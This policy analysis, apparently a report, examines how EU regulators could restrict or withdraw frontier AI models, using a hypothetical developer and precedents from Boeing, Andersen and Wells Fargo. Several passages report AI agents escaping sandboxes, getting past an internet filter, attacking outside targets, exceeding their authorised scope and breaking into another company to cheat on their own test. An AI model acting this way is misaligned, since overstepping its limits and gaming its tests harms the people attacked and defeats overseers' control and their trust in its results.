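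The grounding also hurt airlines and suppliers. Southwest Airlines said it cut the company's operating income by $828 million in 2019. Boeing stopped building the aircraft in January 2020, and Spirit AeroSystems, which made most of its fuselage, laid off about 2,800 workers. These losses have to be weighed against the lives that the grounding may have saved.

### The limit on Boeing's production

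On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had left out four bolts. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection and released them within three weeks. It also barred Boeing from building more than 38 737 MAX aircraft a month until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control.

Boeing had to give the FAA a plan for improving quality and report regularly on measures such as the hours spent redoing faulty work. FAA inspectors also reviewed its production lines. In October 2025, after 21 months, the FAA raised the limit to 42 a month.

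The production limit may have cost Boeing little at first. The company built fewer than 38 aircraft in most months of 2024, partly because it had slowed its own production lines and partly because of a strike that autumn. Its heavy losses that year are therefore little evidence of the limit's effect.

The grounding forced Boeing to fix the fault that had caused the crashes, but it did not make Boeing a careful manufacturer. In May 2024, the US Justice Department said the company had broken the 2021 settlement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. An order aimed at a particular danger can have the same limit. If the AI Office made Larkfield repair L4's unattended mode, the mode might become safe while Larkfield kept skipping assessments.

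### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and employed about 85,000 people. It audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. As regulators began to ask questions, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, and in June a jury convicted it of obstructing justice.

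The firm had already been sanctioned in 2001 for another audit failure, at the rubbish collection company Waste Management. It agreed to a $7 million penalty, then the largest of its kind against a big accounting firm, and accepted an injunction against further violations. These sanctions did not keep it out of trouble, and prosecutors later cited its record as a reason for charging the whole firm instead of a few employees.

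The judge fined Andersen only $500,000 for the obstruction. The much heavier penalty came from a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that bars convicted felons from practising before it. Andersen agreed to stop auditing listed companies by the end of August 2002, which ended its main American business. It could not return by submitting a plan or passing a review.

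In May 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then, little of the firm was left to benefit. If an order drives away a company's customers and staff, a successful appeal may help it very little.

Tens of thousands of employees lost their jobs or had to change firms, although most had nothing to do with Enron. More than 2,000 listed companies needed a new auditor and had only four large firms to choose from.

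The conviction was only one cause of Andersen's collapse. Clients began leaving after the firm admitted shredding documents in January 2002, and many more left after it was charged. It also faced lawsuits from Enron's investors that might have bankrupted it anyway. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell in the days after the admission, apparently because investors trusted those companies' accounts less. Later researchers argued that other news at the time could explain at least part of the fall.

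Andersen disappeared, so it had no later conduct to assess. The effect on other auditors can't be isolated, because in July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a new regulator for auditors and restricted the consulting they could sell to companies they audited.

Andersen's collapse seems to have been unusual, though it is often cited as proof that a criminal conviction kills a company. *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2013) found no listed company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. An audit firm mainly sells its reputation, and it needs official permission to work. A frontier developer also depends on trust, but it owns a model that customers may find hard to replace.

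### Research on deterring companies

Three famous cases can't show what usually works. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. It sorted the attempts into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these.

Regulatory policy was the only single approach that had a statistically significant deterrent effect on companies, and this result varied with the type of study. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect. Combined approaches had a significant effect on both companies and individuals, and this result was consistent across the studies. The researchers concluded that regular inspections with some cooperation or education could reduce offending substantially, but that a mixture of measures would probably reduce it most.

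This does not show that punishment fails. Regulators tend to punish the worst offenders, who may go on to break more rules than other companies even if the punishment helps. A result can also fail to reach significance because the studies are few or measure different things. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the analysis but noted that the available studies were limited for most of its tests.

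An earlier review by largely the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), was more cautious. It covered 106 studies and found a small but consistent effect from combined approaches, a small effect from laws, and mixed effects of regulatory policies on companies. The team rated the evidence as low quality overall and noted that older studies, which may have had weaker designs, were more likely to find an effect. The research organisation 3ie, which grades such reviews, has high confidence in the 2014 review but low confidence in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues.

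California chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which gives clearer evidence of what inspections do. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that injuries at the inspected workplaces were 9.4% lower than at similar ones, and the cost of injuries was 26% lower.

But more inspections do not always help. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India that doubled its inspections of randomly chosen factories. The factories obeyed the rules only slightly more often. The regulator's usual inspections focused on the worst polluters, whereas inspectors on the extra, random visits mostly found minor violations that the regulator did not punish.

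Publicity may spread the effect to other companies. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases about large fines for breaches of American workplace safety rules. He estimated that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. If something similar holds for AI, the Commission could get more deterrence from each measure by publishing what the developer did wrong.

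None of these experiments tested an order to stop selling a product or to stop growing. Such orders are too rare for a statistical comparison, so the evidence about them comes mainly from cases like Wells Fargo and Boeing. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* describes a planned update that would examine whether measures work differently on large and small companies, which would help apply the research to frontier developers.

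### What AI regulators lack

The Federal Reserve and the FAA had advantages that the AI Office does not have.

| | Large US banks | US aircraft makers | Model providers in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official permission to operate or sell | Bank charter | Approval of each design and a certificate for each aircraft | None required |
| Regulator's staff at the company | Permanent | Permanent | No express power to inspect premises |
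| Agreed safety measures | Capital requirements and stress tests | Detailed technical standards | A voluntary code, but no agreed level of safety |
| Something simple to limit | Total assets | Aircraft built each month | No established measure |

The lack of a licence matters most at the start of a case. An aircraft needs a valid certificate to fly, so the FAA can ground it without first proving that Boeing broke a rule. Larkfield needs no permission to sell L4, so the Commission has to justify taking it off the market and may have to defend the decision in court. Once a restriction is in place, however, the Commission could require Larkfield to show that it had fixed the problem, as Wells Fargo had to.

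Permanent inspectors would help the AI Office judge whether Larkfield had improved, but they would not guarantee a correct judgment. In 2010, federal bank examiners knew of some 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices at Wells Fargo but did not follow them up properly, as their agency admitted in 2017. The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the approval work on the 737 MAX. Inspectors need enough independence and expertise to challenge the company, and managers who will support them.

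Safety measures are the hardest thing to copy from other industries. The FAA could require MCAS to compare two sensors and then check that it did, but there is no such simple test for L4's safety. The Wells Fargo case is more encouraging, because "effective" risk management is also a vague standard. The Federal Reserve required reviews by outsiders it had approved, then made its own assessment. The Commission could do the same, although it should define the order's terms more clearly from the start.

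### A growth limit for an AI model

The Commission could also use a milder measure than withdrawal, modelled on the Wells Fargo order. It could forbid Larkfield to sign up new European customers or sell more to existing ones until it had done the missing assessment. Hospitals and banks that already depended on L4 would keep it.

This could still be expensive for Larkfield. Suppose its European revenue from L4 is €50 million a month and would otherwise grow by 5% a month. Holding it at €50 million would cost Larkfield about €16 million in revenue over the first three months and about €236 million over the first year, nearly twice its maximum fine. The pressure would be weak at first and grow for as long as Larkfield delayed. If the model's sales had already stopped growing, there would be no pressure.

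The Commission could probably describe such a limit as a restriction under Article 93, but it would have to explain why the limit was necessary. A limit on sales would also have to cover L4's successors, because a frontier model may be out of date within a year. The order against Wells Fargo lasted for more than seven years because it applied to the whole bank.

A growth limit suits a developer whose internal controls are poor but whose model is not known to be dangerous. If criminals were already using L4 to break into hospitals, a ban on new customers would leave them with their accounts. After the MAX crashes, the FAA grounded the aircraft rather than limiting how many new ones Boeing could sell.

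## Would regulators use these powers against a leading developer?

A regulator would probably make a leading developer switch off one dangerous function after a serious public incident. It is much less likely to take a widely used model off the European market for months, because businesses depend on these models, judges may find the evidence too weak, and the American government may retaliate. None of these obstacles rules out an order, and a well-designed order can avoid several of them.

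### Customers who depend on the model

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that 37% of EU businesses, and 66% of those in Finland, used AI in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Many of them probably use it only for small tasks, and the figure does not show how many rely on any single model. Still, if the Commission suspended L4, ministers in every EU country would hear from angry companies within hours, whereas nobody would know which patients the suspension had protected if it prevented an attack on a hospital in Lyon.

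American officials have a similar worry about their own industry. Rozenshtein thought the US government wanted the Claude shutdown to end quickly because a long ban on a frontier model could weaken confidence in American AI.

Most customers, however, need a good model rather than L4 specifically. In June, Anthropic's customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. Customers' dependence is therefore a good reason to give them notice or to exempt hospitals, but it is a poor reason to leave a dangerous function switched on. It is a stronger objection to switching the function off if no other model can do the work, or if every comparable model has the same fault.

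### Staff and expertise

A Commission official gave Soares the AI Office's staff numbers in July 2026. Critics want higher numbers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes figures from Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and Christoph cites figures from the think tank Pour Demain.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Whole AI Office, July 2026 | 145 |
| Regulation and compliance team | 34 |
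| AI safety team | 38 |
| Extra posts the Commission has proposed | 38 |
| Voss's minimum for the compliance and safety teams | 200 |
| Pour Demain's target for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | 160 |

Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the EU was already expanding the office by 38 people, but those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* expects about 40 new positions to open during 2027. Until then, the same two teams must also handle their new duties on AI systems.

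The AI Office may find it harder to recruit qualified staff than to fund their positions. At least two employees left in 2025 for Britain's AI Security Institute, which Transformer says started with over twice the AI Office's funding. The AI Office can hire outside experts to test a model, but Christoph warns that few independent people are qualified to do it.

On the other hand, there are very few companies to supervise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, which would give the safety team seven or eight people for each. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most capable models. The office probably has enough people for one serious case against Larkfield, but three at once would be difficult. Larkfield could also slow the case by answering every question with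 thousands of pages.

### Proof and the courts

The Commission must also expect a lawsuit. In 2009, it fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for unfair rebates. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because of flaws in the Commission's economic analysis, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024. Losing a case about its first AI order would hurt the Commission more than losing to Intel did, since every other developer would learn which arguments work. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that the dispute over whether the AI Act covers models in testing could lead to the first court cases.

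EU judges have accepted less than full proof when a measure prevents harm. In 1998, the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because it might make bacteria resistant to drugs that people need. Pfizer, the only producer, challenged the ban. Judges refused to suspend it while the case was pending, and they upheld it in 2002 although scientists had not proved the danger. But they required more than a purely hypothetical risk, and as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed.

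That ban was legislation covering several antibiotics, so judges might give the Commission less freedom when it acts against a single company. The Commission would still have a good chance of defending a restriction on the unattended mode if its testers had watched L4 break into practice networks, but a newspaper article about L4 would not be enough evidence.

### Pressure from Washington

Most leading developers are American, and President Trump treats EU action against American technology companies as a trade dispute. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced a trade investigation, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. He also promised new tariffs in retaliation, as South China Morning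 Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026) reported.

EU companies sold goods worth about €530 billion to the United States in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on those goods would cost roughly €5 billion a year. The Commission could therefore provoke tariffs that cost far more than it could collect from Larkfield in fines.

There is some evidence that the threats work. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, tariff threats influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies over the previous 18 months and divided its officials. One official said they avoided needless provocation. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that political pressure stopped the Commission from opening investigations. Both accounts could be true if the Commission opens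 cases as usual but then pursues them more slowly or settles for less.

Washington has leverage besides tariffs. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) found that Trump increasingly exploited Europe's dependence on American digital technology in the trade war. The June export order showed that the US government can cut European customers off from an American model in one evening.

Still, the Commission fined Google and X while it faced these threats. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said that the EU could not be "subject to the will of a third country", according to The Irish Times' *Stand up to Trump on Big Tech, says EU antitrust chief* (2025).

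Sparing AI companies may not protect the EU from US tariffs, either. On 25 November 2026, the US trade representative proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods over alleged industrial overcapacity, a ground unrelated to digital rules. In Cotidianul's *Uniunea Europeană respinge noile tarife vamale impuse de Trump*, Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, says that Trump looks for another legal basis whenever a court strikes one down. If the US will impose tariffs whatever the Commission does about AI, the Commission has less reason to spare AI companies. Two days after the proposal, EU leaders appeared open to a fight over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which relayed reporting by Politico.

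A safety order would also be harder than a fine to call robbery, since the EU would receive no money from it. But Trump could still complain that the EU had removed an American product while leaving products from Mistral, a French developer, on sale. The Commission would need to show that it would treat Mistral the same way.

### Losing investment or new models

Developers can threaten to leave a market or withhold products from it. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat two days later. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU for about four months that year, and in 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

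European leaders want more AI investment. Von der Leyen says the EU needs at least €500 billion for "tech sovereignty", and the EU is raising around €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres. The Commission might therefore hesitate to suspend a model from a company that was considering building a data centre in Spain.

These threats have rarely lasted, because the European market is too valuable. Larkfield would lose €600 million a year by taking L4 out of the EU to avoid a restriction that costs it €200 million. A threat to launch L5 in Europe six months late would be more credible, since the delay would cost Larkfield less. It would hurt European companies that compete with American ones, but it would also give the AI Office time to learn from problems elsewhere.

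### What pushes regulators to act

The incidents of 2026 make it harder for regulators to defend inaction. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen mentioned loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations when she addressed the AI Office's scientific panel in October. The agents involved had attacked targets in Europe, Australia and the United States.

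Officials have also committed themselves in public. Cornelißen reported that on the day the Commission's spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models, he said the AI Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper". In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen says a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, although she suspects that some of these warnings are marketing. If AI agents attacked a European hospital next month, journalists would quote both officials and ask why the Commission had not acted.

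These statements have not hurt the Commission so far, and it has used only its power to request information. But they make it politically harder for the Commission to do nothing after the next incident, so a sudden order after an attack seems more likely than a suspension for a breach that is little known outside Brussels.

### Developers who ask for such a power

On 10 June 2026, two days before the US government forced two Claude models offline, Anthropic's chief executive called for a legal power to block dangerous models. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed regulating them in a similar way to the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four risks:

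- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could make the other three worse.

If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model or reverse its release. Amodei wanted this power limited to the four risks, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

A framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay offers legislators several versions of the power. In one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed a required report or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the developer's safeguards. The agency could fine the developer or bar it from deploying further models until it corrected the violation. The agency could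 restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases.

Under these rules, the agency could block L5 over Larkfield's missing assessment while L4's customers kept their service. Blocking L5 would put real pressure on Larkfield, because it needs a new model to stay competitive, but would disrupt hospitals and banks much less than suspending L4.

To prevent abuse, the agency might have to sue for any remedy rather than act on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get fast court review. In an emergency, a provisional order could take effect immediately but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The letter that Anthropic received two days later met none of these conditions.

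Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The framework covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Start-ups would be exempt, which weakens the first accusation. But a rival would face compliance costs just as it became large enough to threaten Anthropic.

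OpenAI has proposed a weaker version. Government testers would have to evaluate a model before its release, but they could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement is limited by the testing agency's capacity to keep up.

Developers' support for such powers would help the Commission in public argument but probably not in court. Anthropic asked for a power with independent testers and a specific list of violations, and it could argue that Article 93 has neither.

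### The case against a discretionary power

Critics of shutdown powers can point to June as their main example. Rozenshtein describes a letter sent without standards, and based on disputed facts and personal conflicts, to a company already fighting the Pentagon in court. He argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) lists what was missing: who should make the decision, what evidence it should require, and how the public would know it was justified.

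A vague power can also make developers less careful. Suppose an official can suspend L4 for any reason. Larkfield's managers might conclude that a good relationship with the official protects them better than a good assessment, and hire lobbyists instead of testers. The official could also use the threat of suspension to get something unrelated to safety, such as better terms on a military contract, without issuing an order that a court could review.

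Another objection is that officials know too little. Amodei mentions two old versions of this argument. One, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei says Anthropic at first supported only transparency rules because of these problems, and that the risks have since become clear enough for binding rules. A critic could accept his earlier reasoning but doubt that officials have learned enough since then.

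Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Axios that focusing on releases also misses part of the danger, because someone could misuse an unreleased model inside the company or leak it to an adversary. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models within each company. Officials would then get information regularly and have less reason to improvise a response after a phone call.

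The best reply to the critics is that legislators cannot list every danger in advance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company to cheat on their own test. A list of triggers written a year earlier could easily have left that out. Some discretion is therefore useful in an emergency, but that does not justify secret reasons, unequal treatment or an order without an end date. The critics have shown that the June procedure was bad, but not that governments should have no power to stop a model, and Rozenshtein does not claim this.

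### Do the voluntary pauses make orders unnecessary?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work after the 2026 incidents. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
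| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with no new date reported |

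The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The companies stopped within weeks, while the Commission was still writing letters, but this does not show that orders are unnecessary. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and no regulator checked that the machines had really been idle or that the new safeguards worked. OpenAI's experience also counts against relying on pauses, because its August pauses did not solve the problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after the last of them ended, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter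 and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

A company can also abandon a promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may only help a less careful one. An order that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage.

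The companies may instead have acted to forestall orders. They had just seen the US government take two models offline, and the Commission had gained its new powers on 2 August. But OpenAI announced its first pause before the Commission sent its first formal requests, and it also had business reasons to stop runaway agents, since Hugging Face could have sued and customers might have left. The cause of the September pause is even less clear. The Press Trust of India linked it to the chatbot incident, but the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

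The pauses alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. They show that a developer will accept a short delay in training after an embarrassing incident. They provide little evidence about whether it would withdraw a profitable model that thousands of companies already use, because neither company is known to have done that voluntarily in 2026.

Incidents that the public did not know about at the time would be better evidence. For example, OpenAI does not seem to have announced a pause over the RubyGems escape before researchers made the escape public. If companies pause only after public incidents, they are probably responding to outside pressure. A single case can't establish this, since the RubyGems escape may have seemed less serious.

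The Commission could ask for internal messages from the days before each pause and check whether managers discussed regulators, customers or the danger. Records of computer use would show whether the work had stopped. The Commission could also compare companies that had similar incidents but different reasons to fear a regulator.

### The enforcement pyramid

For many regulators, the strongest sanction is too drastic to use. Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed a solution in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. Persuasion, which the regulator uses most often, is at the base. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and back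 down when it complies.

A pyramid for Larkfield's missing assessment might look like this:

| Step | Measure | Cost to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informal talks | Staff time |
| 2 | Formal information request | Staff time and legal fees |
| 3 | Fine | Up to €120 million |
| 4 | Unattended mode switched off in the EU | About €17 million a month |
| 5 | L4 suspended in the EU | €50 million a month |
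| 6 | L4 withdrawn from the EU | €600 million a year |

The pyramid makes the threat of withdrawal more believable because the regulator can escalate in steps instead of going straight from a letter to a shutdown. Suppose Larkfield refuses to cooperate and thinks there is an 80% chance at each stage that the Commission will move to the next. It would put the chance of an eventual withdrawal at about 33% during the informal talks and at 64% once the Commission had switched off the unattended mode. Larkfield would have many chances to give in before a withdrawal, so the Commission would rarely have to order one.

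The method depends on every step being likely. If Larkfield thought each step had only a 50% chance, then during the talks it would put the chance of a withdrawal at 3%, and it might ignore the talks. The Commission may also be unable to order Larkfield to do the assessment, which would leave a gap near the bottom of the EU's pyramid.

Working up the pyramid also takes time. If criminals are using L4 to attack hospitals, the Commission can't begin with an informal conversation. It would have to start at step 4 or 5, which would be harder to justify if it hadn't tried the earlier steps.

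Long cooperation may also make officials too sympathetic to the company. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the power to act themselves. In the EU, such groups can write open letters, but they can't see Larkfield's answers to the AI Office. Sharing those answers more widely would make leaks of trade secrets or dangerous information more likely.

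### Narrow orders and fallback models

An order limited to one function or to new customers does less harm to people who depend on the model. Blocking only the developer's next model, as Anthropic suggests, would spare existing customers that harm.

All three leave some of the danger in place. Customers can rebuild the unattended mode, and a ban on new customers or on L5 lets criminals keep the L4 accounts they already have.

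A regulator could also approve L3 as the fallback for L4 before any emergency, once Larkfield had tested L3 with its most important customers. If the Commission then suspended L4, a hospital's software would switch to L3 within hours, so the Commission would have less reason to fear the consequences of the order.

But L3 may share L4's fault, so the AI Office would have to test both models with the same few staff. Larkfield would also have to keep computers ready to run L3, and these might sit idle. For the most critical customers, a fallback from a different company would be safer, although switching to it would take more work.

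### Triggers, fast review and published reasons

The Commission could announce in advance which events would normally lead to which order. For example, if an agent reached an outside computer without permission, the developer would have to switch off unattended use until it found the cause. Officials who followed such a rule would be less open to accusations of favouritism. American diplomats would also find it harder to argue for an exception, because the Commission would have announced the rule before anyone knew which company would break it. The Commission could publish these rules as guidelines without waiting for a new law.

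Triggers work best for events that are easy to check, such as a missing report. There is no agreement on how much hacking ability makes a model too dangerous to sell, and if the Commission set a cutoff on a test, developers might train their models to score just below it. An automatic suspension would also give Larkfield a reason to hide an escape, unless the Commission promised a narrower order to companies that reported promptly.

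Fast independent review would ease both the fear of losing in court and the fear of abuse. If an emergency suspension of L4 lapsed after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it, a mistaken order would cost Larkfield about €23 million in revenue, rather than €600 million if the case took a year. The Commission could act earlier and on weaker evidence because a mistake would cost less. The EU would probably need new legislation to introduce this kind of review.

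But two weeks is very little time, and Larkfield would know much more about L4 than the judge. If the court ran out of time, a dangerous model would return to the market by default. Legislators could let the judge extend the suspension once, briefly, but they would have to resist adding more extensions, which would eventually make the review slow.

Published reasons would address the main complaint about the June letter, that other developers could not tell what would get a model shut down. They would also make it easier to notice if a regulator treated two similar models differently. But criminals could learn from them how to misuse the model. Security researchers often handle this risk by announcing that a flaw exists and publishing the details only after the company has fixed it. On the first day, the Commission could similarly name the model, the function, the legal basis and the test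 that Larkfield had to pass. It could then describe the method of attack once Larkfield had blocked it.
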